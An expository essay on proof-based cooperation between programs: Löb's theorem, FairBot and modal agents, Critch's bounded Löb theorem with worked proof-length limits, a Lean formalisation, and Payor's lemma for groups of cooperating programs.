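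That limit applies to every search for a proof of any length. Boolos (1994), in *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Explained in Words of One Syllable*, explains that if mathematics is consistent, no claim of the form "claim X can't be proved" can be proved. This follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose S proved that some sentence q has no proof. S would then also prove □q → q, because it had disproved □q. By Löb's theorem it would prove q, and by checking that proof it would prove □q. S would then be inconsistent, because it would have proved both that q has a proof and that q has none.

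As a result, S cannot prove that FairBot defects against anyone, even DefectBot. To conclude that FairBot defects against DefectBot, we have to assume that S is consistent. In the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, its author says that needing this assumption was surprising at first but is obvious in retrospect, because everything follows from a contradiction. Barasz and colleagues handle such cases with a stronger system, PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. Their more selective agent, PrudentBot, needs PA+1 because it has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

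The payoffs appear nowhere in these proofs, so FairBot's cooperation with its copy doesn't depend on (C, C) being better for both players. Swapping the two actions in its code shows this. The new program returns D if it finds a proof that its opponent returns D, and otherwise returns C. By Löb's theorem, this program defects against its copy, so the outcome is (D, D).

### Agents defined by formulas

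Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, whom Barasz and colleagues cite, had earlier tried to find the outcome of such matches by treating them as equations and looking for combinations of actions consistent with both players' strategies. Often there are several such combinations, or none. Let x stand for "the first player cooperates". If two players each copy the other's action, the equation for x reduces to x ↔ x, which both (C, C) and (D, D) satisfy. If one copies and the other does the opposite, it becomes x ↔ not x, which has no solution.

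Putting x inside a box changes this. The equation x ↔ □x describes FairBot against itself. By Löb's theorem, S proves any sentence that satisfies it, so x must be true. The equation x ↔ not □x describes Gödel's sentence, and it also has one solution, "S is consistent". Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that if x appears on the right-hand side only inside boxes, the equation has a solution in which x does not appear, and S proves any two solutions equivalent. Logicians call such a solution a fixed point. Most published proofs of this result also give a method for calculating it.

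Barasz and colleagues use this theorem to define a class of agents. A modal agent is one whose cooperation is equivalent to a formula about what S can prove of its opponent's actions. Every mention of those actions must be inside a box. For FairBot and any opponent X, the formula is

[FairBot(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C].

CooperateBot's formula is "true" and DefectBot's is "false". An agent's formula may also depend on how its opponent acts against other modal agents, as PrudentBot's does with DefectBot. These other agents must be simpler than the agent itself, so that the definitions are not circular.

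When two modal agents meet, we can substitute each one's formula into the other's. For two FairBots this gives x ↔ □□x, with one box from each agent. Barasz and colleagues show that S can prove each agent's cooperation equivalent to the fixed point of the combined formula. Since the fixed point is unique, each match has exactly one outcome, which depends only on the two formulas, so rewriting an agent in another programming language does not change it. CliqueBot has no modal formula, because it treats two logically equivalent versions of itself differently.

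### Working out a match level by level

These matches take only a few lines to solve, because one can evaluate a formula at levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The rule for the box is:

□q is true at level n if q is true at every level below n.

There are no levels below 0, so at level 0 every sentence of the form □q is true. FairBot therefore cooperates with everyone at level 0. At any higher level, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with it at every lower level.

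FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself at level 0. At level 1, each copy checks level 0, where the other cooperates, so both cooperate again. The same happens at every later level. Against DefectBot, FairBot also cooperates at level 0, but DefectBot defects there, so FairBot defects at level 1. It keeps defecting at every later level because level 0 is always among the levels it checks.

The third match in the table comes from an example in Arbital's *Modal combat*. It pairs FairBot with an agent, here called ContraryBot, that cooperates unless S proves that its opponent cooperates with it. The table lists FairBot's action first.

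| Level | FairBot and FairBot | FairBot and DefectBot | FairBot and ContraryBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, C | C, D | C, D |
| 1 | C, C | D, D | D, D |
| 2 | C, C | D, D | D, C |
| 3 and above | C, C | D, D | D, C |

ContraryBot defects at level 1 because FairBot cooperates at level 0, the only level below. It cooperates at level 2 because FairBot defected at level 1, and nothing changes after that.

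Every match settles in this way. Once q is false at some level, □q is false at all higher levels, so a box can change from true to false but never back. A modal agent's formula combines finitely many boxes, so its value can change only finitely many times, as *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* notes. The value the formula settles on is the actual outcome.

The lower levels do not describe a sound system. At level 0 the sentence □(0 = 1) is true, as if S were inconsistent and proved everything. At level 1 □(0 = 1) is false, so S is consistent, but □□(0 = 1) is still true, which means that S wrongly proves its own inconsistency. Each further level removes one more failure of this kind, and a sound system has none. In the match with DefectBot, the fixed point for FairBot's cooperation is □(0 = 1), which is true only at level 0. There FairBot finds a "proof" that DefectBot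 cooperates, and gets the payoff of 0.

The lower levels still matter for what S can prove. Theorems by Segerberg (1971) and Solovay (1976) imply that S proves one of these fixed points exactly when it is true at every level. The column for two FairBots has C at every level, so S proves that they cooperate. The column for DefectBot has one C, at the top, so S cannot prove that FairBot defects.

The levels resemble nested simulations, in which one player simulates the other simulating the first. But when two simulators with a step limit run out of steps, each plays D, whereas at level 0 the box is true and FairBot plays C. The levels also don't correspond to limits on proof length. With a very small k, FairBotₖ defects against its copy because no proof fits within the limit.

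The method can also separate agents that look alike. *Is there only one FairBot?*, a forum discussion, notes that Slepnev's original condition, the one in Barasz and colleagues and a later one by James Payor are logically equivalent. It asks whether every unexploitable modal agent that cooperates with itself and consults no other agents is equivalent to FairBot. One reply says this is true for formulas with no box inside another box, but not in general. Its counterexample is an agent that cooperates if S proves that *S proves* that the opponent cooperates. This agent is unexploitable and cooperates with its copy, but against DefectBot it plays C at levels 0 and 1 and switches to D only at level 2, so its formula is not equivalent to FairBot's.

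A computer can do these calculations. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* checked its results with a program, written by two of its authors, that works out the outcome between any two reasonably simple modal agents.

### From formulas back to programs

The program computes what modal agents would do without running them, since an unlimited search for a proof may never end. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a workshop version of the same work, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) describe the agents as computationally intractable and let them consult an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether a statement has a proof. The agents need no such device when they are defined as formulas of arithmetic.

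Barasz and colleagues begin with programs but prove their theorems about formulas. They call this a "bait-and-switch" and justify it by saying that all their tools have equally useful versions for proofs of limited length. With the right limits, they write, every theorem in the paper also holds for programs that can run. They leave working out those limits to the interested reader.

For FairBotₖ, the proof of c must fit within k symbols, including the coded proofs at lines 3 and 11, and c itself now mentions k.

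## The same argument with proof lengths counted

Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof of cooperation exists, but if every such proof had more than k symbols, both copies of FairBotₖ would defect. Ruling this out requires going through the proof of the theorem again and counting the symbols in each line.

Before they had a careful proof, many people who knew these programs expected the argument to still work with proof lengths counted. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, a post on his website, Critch recalls that several acquaintances had told him so, but that he had never seen a satisfactory argument. He was a little suspicious, since a result can be hard to write up because it is false. He then found a proof, which he posted as a preprint in February 2016. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a version in April 2019 as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's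 Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*. The result is known as the parametric bounded Löb theorem.

### Why the theorem has a parameter

Löb's theorem becomes false if we simply put a length limit on the box, because S can prove □ₖp → p without proving p. For example, suppose S is consistent, p is 0 = 1, and k is 1,000. There are finitely many texts of at most 1,000 symbols, and none of them is a proof of 0 = 1. S can prove this by listing the texts and checking each one. It therefore proves □₁₀₀₀(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, although it does not prove 0 = 1.

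So for any fixed limit, S can prove that its own proofs within that limit are reliable, which Löb's theorem rules out when proofs may have any length. But a proof that lists every text of 1,000 symbols is astronomically long. The forum draft *Loebian cooperation version 2* gets a correct theorem by also limiting the length of this proof. For every N there is a limit M, computable from N, such that if S proves □_M p → p in at most N symbols, then S proves p. When M is large enough, a proof of N symbols is too short to list every text of M symbols.

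Critch's theorem lets the limit vary instead. It replaces the single sentence p with a formula p[k] that takes a number k, so p[10] and p[1000] are different sentences. S must prove, as one theorem covering every k, that if p[k] has a short enough proof, then p[k] is true. S cannot prove this by listing texts, because each k would need its own list and a proof is finite. For FairBotₖ, p[k] is the sentence "FairBotₖ, run on FairBotₖ's code, returns C", which already contains k.

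The theorem concerns a formula p[k] with one free variable k and a computable function f that grows fast enough.

If S proves that □_f p[k] → p[k] for every k > k₁,

then there is a number k₂ such that S proves p[k] for every k > k₂.

□_f is short for the box with limit f(k), and k₂ is the threshold. One proof in S covers every k above k₂. The length of this proof is fixed, so a growing budget eventually exceeds it.

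### What each step costs

The proof in the previous section used three facts about the box. Each fact must now include a proof length, and the argument also needs a fourth rule to handle the parameter. Here log k is the base-2 logarithm, roughly the number of binary digits in k.

If p → q has a proof of length a and p has a proof of length b, both counted in symbols, then combining them gives a proof of q of length a + b plus a small constant. The added length is small because q already occurs in the first proof, so an abbreviation can stand for it.

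The new rule turns a proof for every k into a proof for one particular k, as in FairBotₖ's match with CooperateBot. If S proves "for every k, q[k]" in N symbols, it proves q[k] for a particular k in s(k) ≈ N + c·log k symbols, where c is a constant that depends on how many times k has to be written in the proof.

Turning a proof into a proof that it exists takes more symbols. If p has a proof of n symbols, then □ₙp has a proof of at most E(n) symbols, where E is called the expansion function. Critch's original theorem allows E to be any increasing computable function. Critch and colleagues later assume that E is linear, E(n) = e\*·n for some constant e\*, on the grounds that computers can check proofs in realistic systems in time proportional to their length.

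S must also be able to do this checking from the inside:

S proves □ₙp → □_E(n) □ₙp.

This rule requires S to prove that if p has a proof of at most n symbols, then □ₙp has a proof of at most E(n) symbols. S has no particular proof of p to check line by line, so its argument must cover every possible proof of at most n symbols.

S can also combine checking with specialising. If it has one general proof that q[k] holds for every k, it can check that proof and reason about how to specialise it. It can then prove, again as a single general theorem, that for every k the sentence q[k] has a proof of at most s(k) symbols. The work of checking does not grow with k, because there is only one general proof to check.

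### The proof, line by line

The self-referential sentence L becomes a formula L[k], which is equivalent to "if L[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p[k]". The argument uses three limits on proof length: g(k) for proofs of L[k], h(k) for proofs that such a proof exists, and f(k) for proofs of p[k].

In the table, L and p are short for L[k] and p[k], and □_g, □_h and □_f have the limits g(k), h(k) and f(k). The line numbers match those in the proof without limits. The table leaves out the few symbols that each combination adds.

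| Line | Sentence, for every large enough k | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□_g L → p) | how L is built |
| 2 | L → (□_g L → p) | half of line 1 |
| 3 | □_s (L → (□_g L → p)) | checking and specialising, from line 2 |
| 4 | □_g L → □_(s+g) (□_g L → p) | combining, from line 3 |
| 5 | □_g L → (□_h □_g L → □_(s+g+h) p) | combining, from line 4 |
| 6 | □_g L → □_h □_g L | checking inside S, if E(g) ≤ h |
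| 7 | □_g L → □_f p | lines 5 and 6, if s + g + h ≤ f |
| 8 | □_f p → p | the assumption of the theorem |
| 9 | □_g L → p | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | L | lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □_g L | checking and specialising, from line 10, if s ≤ g |
| 12 | p | lines 9 and 11 |

The steps up to line 7 give the length that a proof of p would have, given a proof of L with g(k) symbols. The proof of p would contain the specialised version of line 2 (s(k) symbols), the proof of L itself, and a proof that the proof of L exists (up to h(k) symbols). The total must be at most f(k), because the assumption in line 8 applies only to proofs of p within that limit.

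The argument could have failed at line 11. L[k] is a claim about proofs of at most g(k) symbols, so the proof of L[k] that ends at line 10 must itself have at most g(k) symbols. Lines 1 to 10 form one general proof of fixed length, and specialising it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols. If g(k) grows faster than log k, the specialised proof fits for all large enough k.

The limits therefore have to satisfy three conditions, where ≪ means that the right-hand side eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the left:

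log k ≪ g(k), E(g(k)) ≪ h(k), h(k) ≪ f(k).

A larger g makes line 11 easier but line 6 harder, because S then has to deal with longer hypothetical proofs of L. A suitable g exists only if f(k) outgrows E(c·log k) for every constant c, which is the precise meaning of "grows fast enough".

### The three limits at k = 2⁴⁰

For FairBotₖ, f(k) is the budget k. Suppose that E is linear, and choose g(k) = (log k)² and h(k) = √k. At k = 2⁴⁰ the limits are:

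| Limit | Symbols |
|---|---|
| log k | 40 |
| g(k) = (log k)² | 1,600 |
| h(k) = √k | 1,048,576 |
| f(k) = k | 1,099,511,627,776 |

We also need the constants to check the conditions, but nobody has published real values for them. Suppose for illustration that the general proof of L has N = 1,000 symbols, that specialising it adds 10·log k symbols, and that proving that a proof exists takes 100 times as many symbols as the proof itself. The specialised proof then has 1,400 symbols, which is within the 1,600 that g allows. A proof that it exists has at most 160,000 symbols, well below h. The sum of s, g and h is 1,051,576 symbols, less than a millionth of the budget.

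A general proof is unlikely to be as short as 1,000 symbols, since it has to contain the coded checking of other proofs. If N were a million instead, (log k)² would be large enough only from about k = 2¹⁰⁰⁶, a number with 303 decimal digits. The threshold is this high because g was chosen to be so small. With g(k) = √k and h(k) = k^(3/4), the limits at k = 2⁴⁰ are about a million for g and a billion for h. The specialised proof of 1,000,400 symbols fits within g, checking it takes about 105 million symbols, and the total is still under a trillion. The programs are the same in both calculations, so the copies may or may not cooperate at a value of k where the inequalities fail.

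### FairBotₖ against its copy

To apply the theorem to FairBotₖ, let p[k] be the sentence "FairBotₖ, run on FairBotₖ's code, returns C", and let f(k) = k.

1. Suppose that p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols. FairBotₖ checks every text of that length, so it finds the proof and returns C, which makes p[k] true.
2. This follows from the program's code in the same way for every k, so S proves □ₖp[k] → p[k] for every k.
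3. By the bounded theorem, there is a k₂ such that S proves p[k] for every k > k₂.
4. S is sound, so for every k > k₂ both copies return C.

The copies also find a proof. Specialising the general proof in step 3 to a particular k adds about log k symbols, so the resulting proof fits within the budget when k is large.

As in the version without limits, the general proof avoids the infinite regress because it does not follow either copy's search. It nests boxes at most two deep. This happens at lines 5 and 6, which refer to a proof in S that a proof of L exists. Because L refers to its own provability, S doesn't need a new sentence for each further level of "the other copy proves that I prove".

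The limits g(k) and h(k) can also make the proof seem longer than it is. When k = 2⁴⁰ and h(k) = √k, line 6 concerns proofs of up to about a million symbols, but the argument contains no text of that length because h(k) appears in it only as a formula.

Critch and colleagues concede that this explanation may not satisfy readers, because the sentence L is abstract and hard to relate to the two programs. They conjecture that L is unnecessary, and that one can prove Löb's theorem with a proof that refers to itself as a whole. This proof would start with "this proof is a proof of C", conclude that C has a proof, use the assumption that C is true if it has a proof, and end with C. In 2022 they listed this as an open problem.

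They also imagine two institutions using such an argument. Each has inspected the other's rules, staff and culture and found that the other will cooperate once it concludes that its counterpart will. The institutions sign a document which predicts that both will cooperate and explains that each can tell what the other will do because members of both can read the document. The document is not a contract and adds no penalties. It works only if both institutions already have the policy that FairBotₖ has in its code.

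### Conditions on f, and an objection about the threshold

The function f(k) has to eventually exceed *every* multiple of log k, as f(k) = k does. Critch and colleagues' printed definition requires only that it eventually exceed *some* positive multiple, which is too weak. Suppose that f(k) is half of log k. A proof of p[k] contains p[k], which contains the number k, so it has at least about log k symbols. No proof is short enough, so □_f p[k] is false whatever p is. The assumption of the theorem would then hold even for a false formula such as "k is not equal to k". Their results about programs that use the whole budget are unaffected, because those use f(k) = k.

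S must also be able to prove that f grows fast, because the inequalities in lines 6, 7 and 11 are steps in a proof inside S. *Math for AI safety* calls this requirement internal domination and lists establishing it as the first task for anyone who wants an explicit threshold. For an artificial example of what can go wrong without it, let p[k] be the sentence "no number up to k encodes a proof of 0 = 1", and define f(k) as k if p[k] is true and 0 otherwise. If S is consistent, f(k) equals k for every k. S can prove □_f p[k] → p[k] for every k, because if p[k] is true, there is nothing to show, and if it is false, the limit is 0 and no proof has 0 symbols. Without the requirement, the theorem would then imply that S proves p[k] for every large k, and hence that S proves its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible. The theorem does not apply here because S cannot prove that this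 f grows. When f(k) is defined directly as k, the inequalities are elementary.

Five months after the preprint, Stevens (2016) raised a different worry about the threshold in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, accepting that the theorem might be true but doubting that it applies to programs that actually run. The axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they also have non-standard models, which are structures that satisfy the axioms but contain extra numbers greater than all the ordinary ones. No set of statements in the language of arithmetic can rule out all such models. Stevens argued that if FairBotₖ reasons in a non-standard model, the threshold might be one of the extra numbers. Cooperation would then begin only at budgets that look infinite to us, which no program we could run would reach.

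The theorem is a statement of ordinary mathematics about S, whereas the objection places the threshold inside S. According to the theorem, there is a number k₂ for which S has a certain proof. That proof contains k₂ written out in binary, so k₂ must be an ordinary number. FairBotₖ checks finite texts against the rules of S, which don't depend on a choice of model. Even if S proved only that some threshold exists, the soundness of S would guarantee an ordinary one. Stevens was right that k₂ has to be a number that a programmer could in principle write down, though the theorem doesn't show that it is small.

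### A proof that a computer has checked

Critch and colleagues list four assumptions about S that Critch's proof uses. S can express every computable function, it can write the number k in about log k symbols, it allows abbreviations, and a proof that checks another proof is longer only by a constant factor. They describe these as typical of real proof systems but don't verify them for a particular one. Duclaux and colleagues did that in November 2026, in the proof assistant Lean 4.

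Their system S is Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each action, and an axiom that one equals 0 and the other equals 1, without fixing which is which. Swapping the two symbols turns any proof into another proof of the same length, and they use this symmetry to settle a match with a different kind of program. A proof in S is a tree. Each point carries a finite set of formulas, and a rule of logic connects it to the points above. The length of a proof is the total number of symbols at all the points, plus the symbols in any term used as an example to show that something exists. Because this length includes every symbol at every point, there are only finitely many proofs of a given length.

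The first two assumptions hold for this system because it extends Peano arithmetic and writes numbers in binary. It has no abbreviations, and the proof does not need them. The fourth assumption was harder, and Duclaux and colleagues proved a polynomial limit of degree 16, which is weaker than a linear one. If a sentence has a proof of n symbols, then S can prove that it has one in a number of symbols that grows at most like n¹⁶. They also proved that S can prove this limit, which line 6 needs. Doubling the length of a proof could multiply the length of the proof that checks it by 65,536, whereas under a linear limit it would only double.

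The weaker limit is still enough because the argument applies E only to proofs of L[k], which have at most g(k) symbols, and g(k) can be a small power of log k. If g(k) = (log k)², the number of symbols needed for checking grows like (log k)³², and k eventually exceeds any fixed power of log k. An exponential limit would not be enough. If E(n) were 2ⁿ, checking a proof of c·log k symbols could take k to the power of c symbols. Since the proof has to contain the number k at least once, c is at least 1, so checking could use up all k symbols allowed.

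So the theorem requires checking time to be far below exponential, but not necessarily linear. This helps because linear checking time was the least certain of Critch's assumptions for any concrete system. Duclaux and colleagues have now proved the weaker bound for one fully specified system.

The whole formalisation has about 159,000 lines of Lean and about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. It took about two months. Duclaux and colleagues break the work down as follows:

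| Part of the work | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| The system S, and the bounded Löb theorem with the cost of checking still assumed | 23,000 |
| Proof of the limit on the cost of checking | 96,000 |
| Outcomes of matches between twelve programs | 20,000 |
| Programs that know only part of their opponent's code | 14,000 |
| Reading guide and audit | 6,000 |

Three fifths of the text went into proving the rule that S can check its own proofs with proofs of limited length. Until that part was finished, the Lean proof that FairBotₖ cooperates with itself had to assume the rule.

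AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of the code, while the human authors designed the definitions, the statements of the theorems and the overall structure. Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that checks proofs, goes through every step, so a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. The development has no gaps and uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. However, the kernel does not check whether a definition captures what its author intended. If the formula for "has a proof of at most k symbols" were wrong, every theorem would still pass but would be about something else. Duclaux and colleagues therefore list ten definitions that a sceptical reader should check, including proof length, the bounded box and the rule for running a program. They also rely on Foundation, an existing library of formal logic, for the basic theory of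 arithmetic and its proofs.

Two other Lean projects study similar programs. Duclaux and colleagues cite a 2026 library by Berns that formalises the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues, which have no limit on proof length. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, formalised nine programs that search for proofs about each other, with handwritten proofs of the outcomes for all 45 pairings. An AI system then re-proved 40 of these outcomes without help.

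### How large k has to be

Duclaux and colleagues prove that a threshold exists for FairBotₖ, but their method doesn't give its value, and nobody has calculated it. To show that S proves □ₖp[k] → p[k] for every k, they argue that this is true in every model of S and then apply Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930, by which any sentence true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from them. This shows that a general proof exists without producing it, so its length N remains unknown.

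The following calculation gives a rough idea of what the degree-16 limit implies. It ignores every constant, and Duclaux and colleagues do not give it. Write n for log k, so that k = 2ⁿ. The smallest useful g is about n, and checking then takes about n¹⁶ symbols, which must be less than 2ⁿ. But n¹⁶ is larger than 2ⁿ for every n from 2 to 108, and falls below it only from n = 109, where k is about 6.5 × 10³². With g(k) = (log k)², checking takes about n³² symbols, which equals 2ⁿ at n = 256 and falls below it afterwards. The budget is then more than 10⁷⁷ symbols. The degree-16 limit therefore leaves no room at k = 2⁴⁰, where the linear limit left plenty.

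The inequalities are sufficient conditions for one proof of cooperation to work, so these numbers don't estimate when cooperation begins. A tighter bound on the work needed to check proofs, or a shorter proof of p[k], could lower the threshold by a huge factor without any change to FairBotₖ. The only certain lower limit is that k must be at least the length of p[k]. Between these limits, the theorem doesn't determine whether the copies cooperate. It doesn't even rule out that they cooperate at one budget and defect at a slightly larger one, because p[k] is a different sentence for each k.

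*Math for AI safety* made this its first open problem in September 2026. The general problem is to find how many symbols the shortest proof of p can need, given a proof of □p → p with a certain number of symbols. With a polynomial answer and explicit constants for one standard system, programmers would know how large a budget to choose. The paper also proposes a smaller experiment, which is to write a bounded proof search for a weak system, run it on two particular programs, and record the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for many pairs would give a first indication of whether that k grows polynomially with the length of the programs' code.

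## Cooperation between programs with different code, and in groups

When FairBotₖ plays its copy, both programs have the same text and the same budget. CliqueBot also cooperates with its copy, just by comparing texts, so cooperation with a copy doesn't yet show any advantage in searching for proofs. The advantage has to come from matches between programs written by different people. The paper in which Critch proved the bounded Löb theorem contains a second theorem, which is about such matches.

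### An allowance for long code

A fixed budget can make FairBotₖ defect against a cooperative opponent whose code is long. FairBotₖ looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and the sentence it must prove contains the opponent's code. Suppose the budget k is 1,000,000 and the opponent always cooperates, but its file contains a comment of ten million random characters. The sentence alone is longer than the budget, so FairBotₖ defects.

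The same can happen between two FairBots. Suppose the second one's budget is a number two million binary digits long, written out in full in its code. The first has a budget of only a million symbols, so it cannot fit the sentence about the second into a proof, and it defects. The second is unexploitable, so it also defects, despite its much larger budget.

Critch therefore lets the budget grow with the opponent's code. Let G be an increasing function. A program Aₖ is *G-fair* if it cooperates whenever S has a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and this proof has at most

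k + G(length of the opponent's code)

symbols. S must also be able to prove from the code of Aₖ that the program behaves this way. FairBotₖ as defined so far has no allowance, but changing the limit in its loop from k to this sum makes it G-fair.

The definition requires a program to cooperate in some cases but never requires it to defect. CooperateBot is therefore G-fair for every G, even though it is easy to exploit. A program that cooperates *only* when it finds such a proof is both G-fair and unexploitable.

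### The robust cooperation theorem

The theorem uses the expansion function E, which gives the cost of proving that a proof exists, and a function f that limits proof lengths inside the argument. It has two conditions:

- f(k) eventually exceeds E(c·log k) for every constant c, but grows more slowly than k.
- G(ℓ) > 6·f(2^ℓ) for every code length ℓ.

Then for any two G-fair programs Aₖ and Bₖ, there is a threshold r such that Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate with each other for all budgets m and n greater than r.

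The bounded Löb theorem has one parameter, whereas two separately written programs have two budgets. Critch gets around this with a single sentence p[k] about eventual cooperation: "for all m and n greater than k, Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate with each other". For each k, this sentence covers infinitely many matches. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, and take any m and n greater than k.
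2. Specialising this proof to m and n gives a proof that Bₙ cooperates with Aₘ. It has at most f(k) + c·log m + c·log n symbols for some constant c, because the added lines only have to write out the two numbers.
3. Aₘ responds to proofs of up to m + G(ℓ) symbols, where ℓ is the length of Bₙ's code. Since k is less than m and f grows more slowly than k, f(k) and c·log m together come to less than m. The code of Bₙ contains n, so ℓ is at least log n. G(ℓ) is then more than 6·f(n), which exceeds c·log n. The proof is short enough, and Aₘ cooperates.
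4. The same reasoning with the roles exchanged shows that Bₙ cooperates. Since m and n were arbitrary, p[k] is true.
5. S can carry out steps 1 to 4 for all large k at once, so it proves □_f p[k] → p[k]. By the bounded Löb theorem, S proves p[k] for every k above some threshold.

To illustrate the second condition, suppose E is linear and let f(k) = (log k)². This f outgrows every multiple of log k and grows more slowly than k, as the first condition requires. Since log 2^ℓ = ℓ, f(2^ℓ) is ℓ², so G(ℓ) must exceed 6ℓ². An opponent with 2,000 symbols of code therefore requires an allowance of more than 24 million symbols. If its programmer adds a comment of 1,000 symbols, the figure rises to 54 million. For the opponent with ten million random characters, it is more than 600 trillion.

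If we replace the linear E with the degree-16 limit that Duclaux and colleagues proved, f would have to outgrow (log k)¹⁶. Choosing f(k) = (log k)¹⁷ then requires G to exceed 6ℓ¹⁷, which is about 8 × 10⁵⁶ symbols for an opponent with 2,000 symbols of code.

A much smaller allowance may be enough, because step 3 uses only c·log n of it. The same outline also works for two FairBots with fixed budgets and no allowance, provided that neither budget is larger than, say, the square of the other. Then c·log n is at most 2c·log m, which is small compared with m.

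### Which differences matter

The theorem's only requirement on the two programs' code is that S can prove each program G-fair. One can be in C++ and the other in Python, and their comments, variable names and order of branches may differ. Their budgets can also differ by any factor, as long as both exceed r. Below r the theorem gives no guarantee, and a program that needs a proof to cooperate will find none and defect if its budget is very small. Because r depends on the pair of programs, the theorem does not give a single budget that works with every fair opponent.

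The theorem applies only if S can prove that the programs have the right behaviour. Suppose a program first checks whether any number up to k encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in S, defects if one does, and otherwise acts like FairBotₖ with the allowance. If S is consistent, the check never finds such a proof, so the program plays exactly as a G-fair program would. But S cannot prove that, for every k, the check finds no such proof, since that would prove its own consistency. The theorem therefore does not apply. Its conclusion could not hold either, because if S proved that two such programs cooperate at every large budget, it would also prove its own consistency.

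The two programs may even use different proof systems. For the setting without length limits, Barasz and colleagues give the condition that the two systems share a common core. Löb's theorem must hold for this core, both systems must prove all of the core's theorems, and the core must be able to prove that they do.

For example, two FairBots can cooperate even though their proof systems contradict each other. One uses PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The second axiom is false, but PA cannot refute it, so the second system is consistent too. Both systems contain PA, which serves as the core. Let a be the sentence that the first program cooperates with the second, and b the sentence that the second cooperates with the first. If PA proves b, then PA+1 also proves b, so the first program cooperates. PA can prove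 this, so it proves □b → a, where □ stands for provability in PA. In the same way, it proves □a → b. The earlier argument for two separately written FairBots then shows that PA proves "a and b", and each program finds this proof in its own system.

The argument requires a suitable core. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, for instance, is too weak to express statements about programs, so a FairBot that searched in it could not formulate the sentence it needs. When budgets are limited, a proof in the core must also fit within each program's budget after translation into that program's system. The machine-checked outcomes in Duclaux and colleagues' work don't test either requirement, because both programs there have the same budget and search in the same system.

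A false axiom can also make a program unsafe, even when it doesn't prevent cooperation. Suppose an opponent searches without limit for a contradiction in PA and returns C if it finds one. It runs forever, and a default rule would count that as D. But the system with the false axiom has a short proof that the search succeeds and the opponent returns C, so a FairBot that relies on this system cooperates and gets 0. Against opponents that halt, a consistent system is enough to prevent this, because it can prove what the opponent returns by writing out the run and so cannot also prove the opposite.

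### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem also applies to groups. Suppose that each of three programs cooperates if S proves that the other two cooperate, and let x be the sentence "all three cooperate". If S proves x, it also proves that any two of the programs cooperate, so all three cooperate. S can prove this implication, □x → x, so by Löb's theorem it proves x.

In February 2023 Critch published another route to group cooperation on LessWrong. It relies on a lemma by James Payor:

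If S proves □(□x → x) → x, then S proves x.

Löb's theorem assumes □x → x, whereas Payor's lemma assumes that x holds if S *proves* □x → x. Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) restates the proof for a group of people, with x as "everyone in the group cooperates". He calls the group trustworthy if □x → x holds, meaning that the group cooperates if it has verified that it will. The lemma then assumes that the group cooperates if it has verified its own trustworthiness.

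| Line | Sentence | Reason | For a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | true whatever x is | A group that cooperates is trustworthy |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | checking and joining, from line 1 | If its cooperation is provable, so is its trustworthiness |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | the assumption of the lemma | Provable trustworthiness leads it to cooperate |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 | The group is trustworthy |
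| 5 | □(□x → x) | checking, from line 4 | Its trustworthiness is provable |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 | The group cooperates |

The assumption about x already contains the self-reference, so this proof doesn't need a specially built sentence like L in the proof of Löb's theorem. It also doesn't use the third provability condition, □p → □□p, which is laborious to prove.

### Three or more programs

Critch's group theorem is stated for three programs, U, V and W, but holds for any number. Each program may search for proofs in its own extension of Peano arithmetic. Let x be "U, V and W all cooperate", and let □x mean that all three systems prove x. Each program cooperates if its own system proves □x → x, which says that if all three systems prove that the whole group cooperates, then it does.

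If all three systems prove □x → x, then all three programs cooperate, which is what x states. This gives □(□x → x) → x, the assumption of Payor's lemma, so x follows. The combined box satisfies checking and joining because each of the three separate boxes does.

Suppose the programs share one system S, and each cooperates only if S proves □x → x, where x says that everyone cooperates. Then no member of the group can exploit another. If one of them cooperates, S proves □x → x, so by Löb's theorem S also proves x, and since S is sound, everyone cooperates. Löb's theorem also implies that, with no limit on proof length, S proves both □x → x and x or neither, so searching for a proof of one gives the same result as searching for a proof of the other. The new programs therefore cooperate in exactly the same cases as a group of FairBots, but the proof is different.

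Payor's *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) describes several related designs. In the simplest, only one of the two programs has to be of the new kind. It pairs an ordinary FairBot V with a program U that cooperates if S proves "if there is a proof that U cooperates, then V cooperates". That sentence describes what V's code does, so S proves it immediately, and U cooperates. This gives a proof that U cooperates, so V cooperates too.

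Payor extends this design to three programs. Each cooperates if S proves that a proof of its own cooperation would make the other two cooperate. All three do cooperate. Suppose the third program's cooperation has a proof. The first two are then in the same position as a pair, so they cooperate. A proof of the third program's cooperation would therefore make the other two cooperate. This meets the third program's condition, so it cooperates, and therefore the first two do too.

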